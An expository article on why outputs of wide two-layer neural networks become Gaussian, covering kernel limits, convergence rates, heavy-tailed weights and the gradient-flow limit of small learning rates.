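# Why the outputs of wide two-layer networks trained with small learning rates are described by a mean and a covariance

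## Two-layer networks, randomness and the two limits

A two-layer neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output. Between input and output is one hidden layer of simple units called neurons, and the number of neurons is the network's width, $m$. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine the function, until the outputs are close to known answers on a set of examples. The weights start at random values, so training the same network twice on the same examples produces two different functions, which may agree closely on some new inputs and poorly on others. This run-to-run variation has no simple description in general. But when the hidden layer is very wide and training takes very small steps, the outputs on any finite set of inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with one dimension per input,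 and its means and covariances determine it completely.

Engineers already gauge uncertainty with deep ensembles, in which they train several networks from different starting weights and check how much the outputs disagree. *Quantifying Uncertainty In Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Descours, Guillin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this repeated training by deriving the variance of the output from equations.

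Write the input as a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers. Neuron $j$ has a weight vector $w_j$, also of $d$ numbers, and a single output weight $a_j$. It computes the weighted sum $w_j \cdot x$, passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ (the activation function, for instance tanh), and multiplies by $a_j$. The network's output is the scaled sum

$$f(x) = s_m \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x),$$

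where the scale factor $s_m$ depends only on the width. For images of 784 pixels and a width of 3,000, this formula contains 3,000 × 785 = 2,355,000 weights.

Training needs a measure of error, here the squared error $\tfrac12 (y - f(x))^2$ between the output and the known answer $y$. Gradient descent changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the change. For a single example $(x, y)$ one step is

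$$a_j \leftarrow a_j + \eta\, s_m\, (y - f(x))\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x),$$
$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \eta\, s_m\, (y - f(x))\, a_j\, \sigma'(w_j \cdot x)\, x.$$

*Normalization effects on shallow neural networks and related asymptotic expansions* (Yu and Spiliopoulos, 2020) studies these updates under stochastic gradient descent, with one randomly chosen example per step. Full gradient descent averages the changes over all the training examples before applying them.

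The weights have to start out random because the update rule gives identical updates to neurons with identical weights. If all the neurons started alike, they would stay alike, and the network could do no more than a single neuron. To avoid this, one usually draws each neuron's pair $(a_j, w_j)$ independently from the same distribution, with $a_j$ independent of $w_j$ and zero on average. Under the update rule, neuron $j$ depends on the others only through $f(x)$, which is a sum over all $m$ neurons, and probability theory has good tools for sums of many independent or nearly independent terms.

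The randomness here is in the starting weights, and later also in the order of the training examples, while the input $x$ stays fixed. Feeding random inputs to one network with fixed weights also produces a spread of outputs, but that spread describes how a single function varies across inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates an average over inputs, which it calls "quenched" to distinguish it from the "annealed" average over weights.

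### Sums of many random terms

At a fixed input, each neuron contributes a random number $z_j = a_j \sigma(w_j \cdot x)$, and before training the $m$ contributions are independent draws from one distribution. Let $\mu$ be the mean of that distribution and $v$ its variance. By the law of large numbers, the average of the $m$ terms comes as close to $\mu$ as one likes, with probability approaching one as $m$ grows. The central limit theorem describes the error that remains at finite $m$. Magnified by $\sqrt m$, it approaches a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $v$, whatever the shape of the distribution of the single terms:

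$$\frac1m \sum_{j=1}^m z_j \to \mu, \qquad \sqrt m \left( \frac1m \sum_{j=1}^m z_j - \mu \right) \to \mathcal N(0, v).$$

Suppose a biased coin lands heads with probability 0.2, and we score heads as 1 and tails as 0. One toss has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.4. The average over 100 tosses has standard deviation $0.4/\sqrt{100} = 0.04$, so about 95% of such runs give a fraction of heads between 0.12 and 0.28. Over 10,000 tosses, the standard deviation is 0.004 and the range narrows to between 0.192 and 0.208. The average concentrates, meaning that its spread shrinks to zero as the number of tosses grows. The magnified error, which is $\sqrt{n}$ times the difference between the average over $n$ tosses and 0.2, has standard deviation 0.4 in both cases, but its distribution becomes more symmetric. Its skewness, a standard measure of asymmetry that is zero for a Gaussian, falls from 1.5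 for a single toss to 0.15 for 100 tosses and 0.015 for 10,000.

Cumulants show where the Gaussian shape comes from. They are a sequence of numbers $\kappa_1, \kappa_2, \kappa_3, \dots$ that describe a distribution, beginning with its mean and variance, and for a Gaussian all of them after the second are zero. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, define them through the logarithm of a function that factorises for independent variables, and for this reason the cumulants of independent terms simply add. Multiplying a random number by $c$ multiplies its $n$-th cumulant by $c^n$. A sum of $m$ independent terms, scaled by $s_m$, therefore has $n$-th cumulant

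$$m\, s_m^{\,n}\, \kappa_n .$$

With $s_m = 1/m$, the $n$th cumulant of the output is $\kappa_n / m^{n-1}$. The mean does not depend on the width, the variance falls as $1/m$, and the higher cumulants fall faster. With $s_m = 1/\sqrt m$, the $n$th cumulant is $\kappa_n\, m^{1 - n/2}$. The mean then grows as $\sqrt m\, \kappa_1$, unless the starting weights have zero mean, which removes this term. The variance does not depend on the width, while the third cumulant falls as $1/\sqrt m$ and the fourth as $1/m$, so the output distribution approaches a Gaussian as the width grows.

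This calculation assumes that the cumulants exist. The central limit theorem needs only a finite variance, so it would not apply to output weights drawn from a distribution with tails so heavy that the variance is infinite. The Gaussian also describes ordinary deviations better than extreme ones. With 100 tosses of the rigged coin, a fraction of zero lies five standard deviations below the mean. The Gaussian approximation gives a probability of about 3 in 10 million to values below zero, which cannot occur, while the true chance of no heads is about 2 in 10 billion.

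### The 1/√m and 1/m scalings

The two choices of $s_m$ in that calculation are the two standard ways to scale a wide network. The outputs themselves concentrate only under 1/m scaling, where each output is an average over neurons. Under 1/√m scaling, they stay random at every width, but their distribution approaches a Gaussian as the width grows. The table assumes that each neuron's contribution has mean zero and standard deviation 1 before training.

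| | 1/√m scaling | 1/m scaling (mean-field) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_j a_j \sigma(w_j \cdot x)$ | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_j a_j \sigma(w_j \cdot x)$ |
| Spread of untrained outputs, m = 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Spread of untrained outputs, m = 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Output as m grows | random and Gaussian | a fixed number |
| Shift in each neuron's contribution that moves the output by 1, m = 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |

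The last row accounts for most of the difference in how the networks train. If every contribution shifts by $\delta$ in the same direction, the output shifts by $m s_m \delta$, which is $\sqrt m\, \delta$ under 1/√m scaling and $\delta$ under 1/m scaling. A wide network under 1/√m scaling can therefore fit its training data while each neuron barely moves, and its output stays nearly linear in the weights during training. Under 1/m scaling the neurons have to move much further. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, illustrate this with a target built from two directions in input space. Mean-field neurons move far from their starting points and line up with those directions, whereas the weights under the other scaling stay close to where they began. Feature learning is change in the hidden neurons large enough to alter how the network responds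 to further training, and *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) uses "feature learning regime" and "mean-field limit" interchangeably.

The learning rate has to change with the scaling. One step changes each weight by an amount proportional to $\eta s_m$. The output adds up the effects of $m$ such changes and multiplies by $s_m$ again, so it changes by an amount proportional to $\eta\, m\, s_m^2$. This amount is $\eta$ under 1/√m scaling and $\eta/m$ under 1/m scaling, so 1/m scaling needs a learning rate $m$ times larger to train at the same speed.

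The Gaussian claims so far concern untrained networks. The central limit theorem for independent terms does not automatically apply to trained ones, because the shared error $y - f(x)$ makes the neurons depend on one another as soon as training begins. The two scalings still behave differently after training. Yu and Spiliopoulos summarize the known results for both, assuming smooth bounded activation functions and squared error. Under 1/√m scaling, the limiting output starts from a random Gaussian value and then follows an equation with no further randomness. Under 1/m scaling, the limit is not random, and the output of a finite-width network fluctuates around it by an amount of order $1/\sqrt m$. Descours and colleagues prove that these fluctuations are also Gaussian in the limit. The Gaussian is therefore part of the leading-order output under 1/√m scaling, whereas under 1/m scaling it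 is a correction that shrinks as the width grows.

For intermediate scales $s_m = m^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ strictly between 1/2 and 1, Yu and Spiliopoulos find that the output concentrates, with a spread of order $m^{-(\gamma - 1/2)}$, but the distribution of the neurons' weights keeps its initial form in the limit. Such networks therefore have neither the randomness of the 1/√m case nor the feature learning of the 1/m case. This fits Golikov's 2020 classification, in which every infinite-width limit of a two-layer network other than the two standard ones is degenerate in some sense, according to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026).

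Most programmers use neither formula exactly. According to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026), the usual set-up, which is also the default in the software library PyTorch, has no explicit scale factor and instead gives wider layers smaller starting weights. Before training, this is essentially equivalent to $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, because output weights with variance $1/m$ give the same distribution of outputs as weights with variance 1 and a factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front. During training the two differ, because $s_m$ also appears in the update rule, so theorems for $1/\sqrt m$ scaling do not apply without changes.

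Yu and Spiliopoulos trained networks with widths from 100 to 3,000 to classify the MNIST images of handwritten digits, and test accuracy rose steadily as $\gamma$ went from 0.5 to 1. This is evidence that 1/m scaling works better on one easy task, and they saw the same ordering with a deeper, convolutional network on the CIFAR10 photographs. The 1/√m scaling is mathematically attractive because its limit is a linear problem that one can solve, whereas 1/m scaling requires following a whole distribution of neurons as it changes.

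### How many numbers a Gaussian needs

For $P$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_P$, the outputs of one network form a list $(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_P))$. Each new draw of the starting weights gives a new list, and its entries vary together because the same neurons produce all of them. The central limit theorem also holds for sums of random vectors, so under 1/√m scaling the whole list becomes jointly Gaussian as $m$ grows with $P$ fixed. A random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is called a Gaussian process.

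The covariances describe how the outputs at different inputs vary together, which the mean and variance at each input do not. Suppose that, across many networks, the outputs at $x_1$ and $x_2$ are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their covariance is 0.8. Among the networks whose output at $x_1$ is 1, the output at $x_2$ then has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, compared with 0 and 1 across all the networks.

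A Gaussian on $P$ inputs has $P$ means and $P(P+1)/2$ covariances, counting each variance as the covariance of an output with itself. For $P = 2$ that makes 5 numbers. For $P = 1{,}000$ it makes 501,500, which nobody would call a handful. "A few summary statistics" is a fair phrase only by comparison with a general distribution, whose description may need the averages of products of three outputs, of four, and so on without end. With 1,000 inputs there are 167,167,000 distinct averages of three-fold products alone. For a Gaussian these contain nothing new. When the means are zero, all the odd ones vanish and the even ones follow from the covariances. Writing $K_{ij}$ for the covariance of the outputs at $x_i$ and $x_j$, the four-fold average is

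$$\mathbb E[f(x_1) f(x_2) f(x_3) f(x_4)] = K_{12}K_{34} + K_{13}K_{24} + K_{14}K_{23},$$

a rule that Helias and colleagues present under its usual name, Wick's theorem.

Before training, a single function of two inputs, the output kernel $K(x, x')$, gives all half a million covariances, so they don't have to be measured separately. The kernel depends only on the activation function and the distribution of the starting weights. A small, fixed number of quantities can also provide a description for any number of inputs, but this requires data with a simple structure and a different set of statistics, called the order parameters.

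## Before training: Gaussian outputs and nearly fixed kernels

Under 1/√m scaling, the untrained outputs at any fixed inputs $x_1, \dots, x_P$ become jointly Gaussian as the width grows. To prove this, it is enough to show that every weighted combination of the outputs becomes Gaussian. Any such combination is itself a scaled sum over neurons,

$$\sum_{i=1}^P t_i f(x_i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j h_j, \qquad h_j = \sum_{i=1}^P t_i\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x_i),$$

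and the terms $a_j h_j$ are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero. If that distribution has a finite variance, the one-dimensional theorem finishes the proof.

The covariance comes from multiplying two outputs and averaging over the starting weights. Products that involve two different neurons average to zero, because their output weights are independent with mean zero. The remaining $m$ products all have the same average, and the factor $1/m$ in front cancels their number:

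$$K(x,x') = \mathbb E[f(x)f(x')] = \mathbb E[a^2]\;\mathbb E_w\big[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x')\big].$$

This holds exactly at every width.

Radford Neal first proved the Gaussian limit, in work on Bayesian inference published in the mid-1990s. Neal wanted to know which distribution over functions a given distribution over weights implies. His proof shows that a limiting Gaussian process exists but, according to Williams in *Computing with infinite networks*, does not give the covariance function needed to use it. Williams derived it for certain activation functions and weight distributions.

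### The output kernel of a ReLU network

A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$. Suppose all weights are standard normal and all inputs have length 1. Then the sums $u = w\cdot x$ and $u' = w\cdot x'$ are also standard normal, with correlation $x\cdot x' = \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs. The average over the $d$ weights in $w$ therefore reduces to an average over $u$ and $u'$.

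At equal inputs, half of the draws of $u$ are negative and contribute nothing, so $K(x,x)$ is half of $\mathbb E[u^2] = 1$, or 1/2. At orthogonal inputs $u$ and $u'$ are independent, and the average of the product is the square of $\mathbb E[\max(0,u)] = 1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$. This gives $K = 1/(2\pi) \approx 0.159$. For the angles in between, Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, solved the integral while looking for similarity functions to use in support vector machines, an older method of classification. Half of their first-order "arc-cosine kernel" is the output kernel:

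$$K(\theta) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

The outputs at orthogonal inputs have a correlation of $0.159/0.5 \approx 0.32$ because a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative. Its mean is therefore positive at both inputs, and the same random $a_j$ multiplies both activations. Subtracting $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ from the activation function makes the covariance at orthogonal inputs zero and reduces the variance from 0.5 to 0.341. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, use this shift in deep networks, where the correlation between different inputs goes to zero with depth exactly when a nonlinear activation function has zero mean under the standard normal distribution.

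Opposite inputs, at $\theta = \pi$, have $K = 0$ because each neuron is active at only one of them. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the outputs at $x$ and $-x$ are independent in the infinite-width limit. At finite width they are still slightly dependent. If more neurons than usual are active at $x$, fewer are active at $-x$, so the squares of the two outputs have a covariance of $-1/(4m)$.

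$K$ depends on the output weights only through their variance, but on the whole distribution of the hidden weights. For example, if the inputs are two-dimensional and the hidden weights are random signs, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, then $K$ for the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is 1/4, compared with 0.159 for Gaussian weights. Rotating both inputs by 45 degrees reduces $K$ to zero, because one of the two sums $w \cdot x$ and $w \cdot x'$ is then always zero. The distribution of Gaussian hidden weights is the same in every direction, so $K$ depends only on the angle between the inputs when they have unit length.

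### How far a finite network is from Gaussian

When the output weights are Gaussian, there is a neat way to see where the deviation at finite width comes from. Hanin (2024), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, starts from the observation that the output is exactly Gaussian once the hidden weights are fixed, because it is then a sum of Gaussian $a_j$ with fixed coefficients. Its variance, given the hidden weights, is

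$$V = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \sigma(w_j\cdot x)^2 .$$

Each draw of the hidden weights gives a slightly different $V$, so the output over all draws follows a mixture of Gaussians with slightly different variances. This mixture has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a single Gaussian.

The usual measure of this is the excess kurtosis, the fourth cumulant divided by the square of the variance. For given hidden weights the average of $f^4$ is $3V^2$, so

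$$\text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{3\,\mathbb E[V^2]}{(\mathbb E[V])^2} - 3 = \frac{3\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}{(\mathbb E[V])^2}.$$

For ReLU with unit inputs, $\mathbb E[\sigma^2] = 1/2$ and $\mathbb E[\sigma^4] = 3/2$. One neuron's $\sigma^2$ therefore has variance $3/2 - 1/4 = 5/4$, and $V$, an average of $m$ such terms, has variance $5/(4m)$. Dividing by the squared mean, $1/4$, and multiplying by 3 gives an excess kurtosis of $15/m$.

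At a width of 100, the output's excess kurtosis is 0.15, and about 0.36% of untrained networks have an output more than three standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian. At a width of 1,000, the share is 0.28%, and detecting the difference from a Gaussian would take hundreds of thousands of networks.

The higher cumulants shrink faster. For the same ReLU network, the sixth cumulant divided by the cube of the variance is $660/m^2$, and the odd cumulants are zero because $a_j$ and $-a_j$ are equally likely. With a single hidden layer, these powers of $m$ follow from adding the cumulants of independent neurons. Hanin's theorem extends them to networks with more hidden layers, where the later neurons all depend on the same earlier ones. The $k$-th joint cumulant of the outputs is still zero for odd $k$ and of order $m^{1-k/2}$ for even $k$. The even cumulants also grow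 with the number of layers $L$, and in the cases that Hanin solves explicitly (the fourth, sixth and eighth), the ratio $L/m$ controls their size. At a given width, a network with one hidden layer is therefore about as close to Gaussian as possible.

Skewed output weights slow the output's convergence to a Gaussian. In *Wide Neural Networks*, Carvalho, Costa and colleagues (2023) write the density of a two-layer network's output as a Gaussian plus corrections in powers of $1/\sqrt m$. The $1/\sqrt m$ term appears only if a single neuron's contribution has a non-zero third moment. They sampled a network of 2,000 sigmoid neurons 80,000 times, with all parameters uniform between $-1/2$ and $1/2$, and the outputs looked Gaussian. With 300 neurons and a strongly skewed parameter distribution, 150,000 samples were clearly non-Gaussian. At that width, the skewness of the sum is still about a seventeenth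 of the skewness of one neuron's contribution.

### The tangent kernel

The gradient of the output is the list of its derivatives with respect to all the weights. For one neuron these are

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial a_j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x), \qquad \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,a_j\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,x .$$

The tangent kernel is the inner product of the gradients at two inputs: multiply the corresponding derivatives and add up over all weights. The result is

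$$\Theta_m(x,x') = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \sigma(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x') \;+\; (x\cdot x')\,\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m a_j^2\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x').$$

If the error at $x$ is $e$, a small training step on $x$ changes the output at $x'$ by approximately $\eta\, e\, \Theta_m(x',x)$. This is why the kernel $\Theta_m$ governs training in wide networks.

Both sums are averages over neurons, because each derivative has a factor $1/\sqrt m$ and a product of two has a factor $1/m$. As $m$ grows, the kernel therefore approaches a fixed limit $\Theta$, with an error of order $1/\sqrt m$, even though the output remains random.

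With standard normal weights the average of products of activations approaches $K$. For ReLU, $\sigma'$ is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, so the average of products of gradients approaches the probability that a neuron is active at both inputs. That probability is $(\pi-\theta)/(2\pi)$, half of another kernel that Cho and Saul calculated. For unit inputs, then,

$$\Theta(\theta) = K(\theta) + \cos\theta\,\frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta + 2(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

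| Angle between inputs | Output kernel K | Tangent kernel Θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 60° | 0.304 | 0.471 |
| 90° | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 120° | 0.054 | −0.029 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 |

The two kernels are equal at 90 degrees, where the factor $x\cdot x'$ is zero and the gradient term vanishes. At 120 degrees they have opposite signs. The outputs at two such inputs are slightly positively correlated across random initializations, but a training step that raises one output lowers the other slightly.

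At a finite width, the kernel still varies between random initializations. At equal inputs, the average of products of activations is the $V$ of the kurtosis calculation. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{5/4}/\sqrt m \approx 1.12/\sqrt m$, which at $m = 1{,}000$ is 0.035, or 7% of its mean of 0.5. The full kernel $\Theta_m(x,x)$ varies less relative to its mean. An active neuron contributes $u^2 + a^2$ to it and an inactive one contributes nothing, so a single term has mean 1 and variance 3, and the kernel's relative standard deviation is $\sqrt{3/m}$. This is 17% at a width of 100, 5.5% at 1,000 and 1.7% at 10,000, so "nearly fixed" is a fair description at a width of 10,000 but a generous one at 100.

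These figures are for a single pair of inputs. For a network with one-dimensional inputs, Carvalho and colleagues bound the error at all pairs of inputs between $-1$ and 1 at once, with high probability, by slightly more than a constant times $\sqrt{\log m}/\sqrt m$. Covering every pair therefore makes the bound only slightly larger. Under their conditions, the bound also holds throughout training, although the kernel drifts.

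### Averages over neurons and squared outputs

It is tempting to conclude that quantities quadratic in the output weights stop being random in wide networks. This is true of the gradient part of $\Theta_m$ and false of the square of the output. Written out,

$$f(x)^2 = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m a_j^2\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)^2 \;+\; \frac1m\sum_{j\neq k} a_j a_k\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_k\cdot x).$$

The sum over single neurons is an average and concentrates at $K(x,x)$ as the network widens. The sum over pairs of different neurons has mean zero. Its $m(m-1)$ terms are uncorrelated, except that each pair appears twice, and the sum has variance $2K(x,x)^2(1-1/m)$, which does not shrink with width. In the infinite-width limit, all the randomness in $f(x)^2$ therefore comes from products of different neurons.

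Since $f(x)/\sqrt K$ approaches a standard normal variable, $f(x)^2/K$ approaches a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom, which has mean 1 and variance 2. For the ReLU network, the variance at finite width is $2 + 15/m$, so adding neurons shrinks only the second term. The middle 90% of the limiting distribution runs from 0.004 to 3.84, a factor of almost 1,000. By comparison, the standard deviation of $V$ at a width of one million is 0.2% of its mean.

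In a simulation, averaging $\sigma^2$ over the hidden neurons of a single network of width 1,000 estimates $K(x,x)$ to within about 7%. Averaging squared outputs over independently initialised networks takes 400 networks to reach the same precision, because each squared output has a relative standard deviation of about $\sqrt 2$.

The squared output can vary substantially between networks even when averaged over many inputs. For 1,000 mutually orthogonal inputs and a very wide ReLU network, the average of $f(x_i)^2$ varies between networks by 45% of its mean, because the outputs are all correlated. With the shifted ReLU, whose outputs at orthogonal inputs are independent in the limit, the figure would be 4.5%.

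Hanin calls averages over the neurons of a layer "collective observables". They have the form $\frac1m\sum_j g(\cdot)$, where $g$ depends on one neuron at a time. The paper's hardest technical step is showing that in deep networks these averages concentrate as fast as they would if the neurons were independent. With one hidden layer the neurons are independent, so this is immediate. In practice, one can tell whether a quantity concentrates by counting its sums over neurons. A single average concentrates, while a product of two outputs generally stays random.

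### Rates of convergence

The limit theorem does not specify how wide a network must be for its output to be close to Gaussian. For one input, the Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the largest gap between the cumulative probabilities of a scaled sum and those of its Gaussian limit, provided the terms have a finite third moment. For the ReLU network, the bound is about $1.7/\sqrt m$, or 0.055 at width $m = 1{,}000$. The true gap, estimated from the excess kurtosis, is about $0.34/m$, or 0.0003. The bound is much larger because the theorem also covers skewed terms, whereas symmetry removes the $1/\sqrt m$ contribution here.

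The faster rate is the correct one for Gaussian weights. In *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023) measure closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. At one input, they prove that this distance is at most a constant times 1/width, with a matching lower bound. For several inputs, they obtain a rate of $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$ in a related distance and conjecture that the true rate is 1/width. Later results, collected in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026), reach 1/width on finite sets of inputs, provided the limiting covariance matrix is invertible.

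A rate is of limited use without its constant, and with many inputs the constant becomes the main concern. Wiederhold and colleagues work with the quadratic Wasserstein distance: pair each draw of the network's outputs with a draw from the Gaussian, choose the pairing that brings them closest, and take the root-mean-square gap. They adapt an earlier bound of the form $C/\sqrt m$, in which

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb E\,\|\sigma\sigma^\top - K\|^2}{\lambda}} .$$

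Here $\sigma$ is the vector of one neuron's activations at the $P$ inputs, $K$ is the matrix of output covariances (with output weights of variance 1), and $\lambda$ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of $K$. The numerator measures how much the products of one neuron's activations vary around their mean. For ReLU, $C \approx 1.6$ for one input, 2.9 for two orthogonal inputs and 83 for a hundred. At a width of 1,000, the bound for one input is 0.05, which is small compared with the output's standard deviation of 0.71. For a hundred inputs the bound is 2.6, while the vector of outputs has a typical length of 7. So even if a network is wide enough to look Gaussian at each single input, this bound does not guarantee that it is close to Gaussian at a hundred inputs jointly.

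For polynomial activation functions and inputs in a bounded region, Wiederhold and colleagues show that $C$ grows no faster than $\sqrt P$. The width must then grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs for the bound to remain informative. Measured per input, the error no longer depends on $P$, and they use this to derive a bound of order $1/\sqrt m$ on the largest gap between the network and its Gaussian limit anywhere in the region. This is a stronger result than convergence at every finite set of inputs, which does not by itself imply that the random functions converge as whole functions.

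Two papers from 2026 drop the assumption of Gaussian weights. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito, 2026) allows output weights from any distribution with mean zero, a fixed variance and a finite third moment. The proof uses Lindeberg's method, which replaces the weights one at a time with Gaussian ones of equal mean and variance and adds up the errors. For a two-layer network, one expands a smooth function of the output in the weight being replaced. The terms up to second order agree before and after the replacement because the means and variances match. Each replacement therefore gives an error of third order in $a_j/\sqrt m$, or $m^{-3/2}$, and the $m$ errors add up to at most order $m^{-1/2}$. This leads to a Wasserstein bound of order $1/\sqrt m$. The hidden weights must stay Gaussian, since no averaging removes the effect of their distribution. The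 activation function must be bounded and have three bounded derivatives, which allows tanh but excludes ReLU.

*Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) covers ReLU and also allows non-Gaussian hidden weights. The rate is again $1/\sqrt m$. The theorem for one hidden layer requires weights with 20 finite moments at one input and 40 at several, and Gaussian biases (random constants added to each neuron's weighted sum and to the output). Its explicit constant contains a factor of $7\cdot 2^{20}$, about 7 million, and other large factors, so the theorem establishes the rate but gives no useful guarantee at any width used in practice. These requirements come from a proof built to handle any number of layers. For a two-layer network at one input, the Berry–Esseen theorem gives the same rate from three moments, with a constant below 2 in the ReLU example.

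If the output weights are random signs instead of Gaussian, $K$ stays the same, but the excess kurtosis of the ReLU network's output falls from $15/m$ to $3/m$. The limit depends only on the variance of the output weights, but how fast the network approaches it depends on their higher moments.

### Heavy-tailed starting weights

These results require each neuron's contribution to have a finite variance. Suppose the output weights instead follow a standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has neither a mean nor a variance, and the activation function is the sign of $w_j\cdot x$. The average of $m$ independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as one of them, so under $1/m$ scaling the output does not concentrate as the width grows. It lies outside the range from $-1$ to $1$ in half of all networks at any width. Under $1/\sqrt{m}$ scaling, its typical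 size grows without limit as $m$ increases. The largest of $m$ Cauchy weights is typically of order $m$, the same order as the whole sum, so a few neurons largely determine the output.

The Cauchy distribution belongs to the family of stable distributions, whose defining property is that sums of independent copies keep the same shape. An index $\alpha$ between 0 and 2 describes the tails. The Gaussian has $\alpha = 2$, the Cauchy distribution has $\alpha = 1$, and every member with $\alpha < 2$ has infinite variance. Neal had shown that symmetric stable output weights lead to stable outputs at a single input. Der and Lee, in *Beyond Gaussian Processes*, proved the joint result for bounded activation functions. The right scale factor is $m^{-1/\alpha}$, and the outputs at any finite set of inputs converge to a jointly stable distribution with

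$$\mathbb E\Big[e^{\,i\sum_k t_k f(x_k)}\Big] \to \exp\Big(-s^\alpha\,\mathbb E_w\Big|\sum_k t_k\,\sigma(w\cdot x_k)\Big|^\alpha\Big),$$

where $s$ sets the spread of the weights. At $\alpha = 2$ the exponent is quadratic in the numbers $t_k$, and its coefficients are, up to a constant factor, the covariances $K(x_k,x_l)$. For smaller $\alpha$ it is no longer quadratic, and no matrix of covariances can stand in for it. One needs a whole distribution over directions in the space of outputs, and the summary by mean and covariance is lost.

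Even finite variance does not guarantee a Gaussian limit when the weights have different distributions. Der and Lee give an example with output weights $a_j = \pm 2^{-j}$ with random signs, no scale factor and the sign activation function. The signs act like the digits of a binary number, so the output is uniform between $-1$ and 1. The first neuron accounts for three quarters of the variance. The general condition for a Gaussian limit, also due to Lindeberg, is that every neuron's share of the sum becomes negligible as the width grows. If the weights are bounded, it is enough for their total variance to grow without limit.

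Bordino, Favaro and Fortini (2023) explain in *Infinitely wide limits for deep Stable neural networks* that the scale factor needs an additional logarithm of the width when the hidden and output weights are both stable and the activation function is ReLU. They also report an earlier result that the tangent kernel of such a network stays random in the limit. This is probably because the formula for $\Theta_m$ contains the squares $a_j^2$, and a few enormous ones dominate their sum at every width. Such networks may still be worth studying, since Bordino and colleagues cite experiments in which convolutional networks with stable weights classified more accurately than those with Gaussian weights.

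Between these extremes, some of the results hold and others fail. Suppose the hidden weights are Gaussian but the output weights follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has finite variance and an infinite fourth moment. The ReLU network's outputs still become Gaussian under 1/√m scaling, although their kurtosis is infinite at every finite width. The tangent kernel still approaches a fixed limit, but its error shrinks only as $m^{-1/3}$ because the squared output weights have infinite variance. Halving this error takes eight times as many neurons instead of four.

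## What a small learning rate removes

Large width makes the untrained outputs Gaussian and the tangent kernel nearly fixed. Separately, a small learning rate turns the discrete training steps into a smooth path and averages out the noise from processing the examples in random order.

### From steps to gradient flow

Training time $T$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. If $T$ stays fixed while $\eta$ shrinks, the weights make more and smaller moves. In the limit they follow gradient flow, the differential equation

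$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla L(w),$$

where $w$ stands for all the weights and $L$ is the average error on the training examples. As Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, point out, gradient descent is Euler's method for this equation: follow the current slope for a time $\eta$, then recompute it.

Suppose an error shrinks by a factor $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. After time $T$, which takes $T/\eta$ steps, the remaining fraction is $(1-\eta\lambda)^{T/\eta}$, which approaches $e^{-\lambda T}$ as $\eta$ goes to zero. With $\lambda = T = 1$, ten steps at learning rate 0.1 leave $0.9^{10} = 0.349$ of the error, and a hundred steps at 0.01 leave $0.99^{100} = 0.366$. Gradient flow leaves $e^{-1} = 0.368$. The relative gap is about $\eta\lambda^2T/2$, here 5% and 0.5%, so it falls in proportion to the learning rate.

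In a wide network under 1/√m scaling, the rates $\lambda$ are the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel matrix on the $P$ training inputs, divided by $P$ because full gradient descent averages over examples. (Under 1/m scaling, $\eta/m$ takes the place of $\eta$ in these formulas.) Along each eigenvector the error has its own factor $1-\eta\lambda$. It shrinks only if this factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, so training converges in every direction only if

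$$\eta < \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}}.$$

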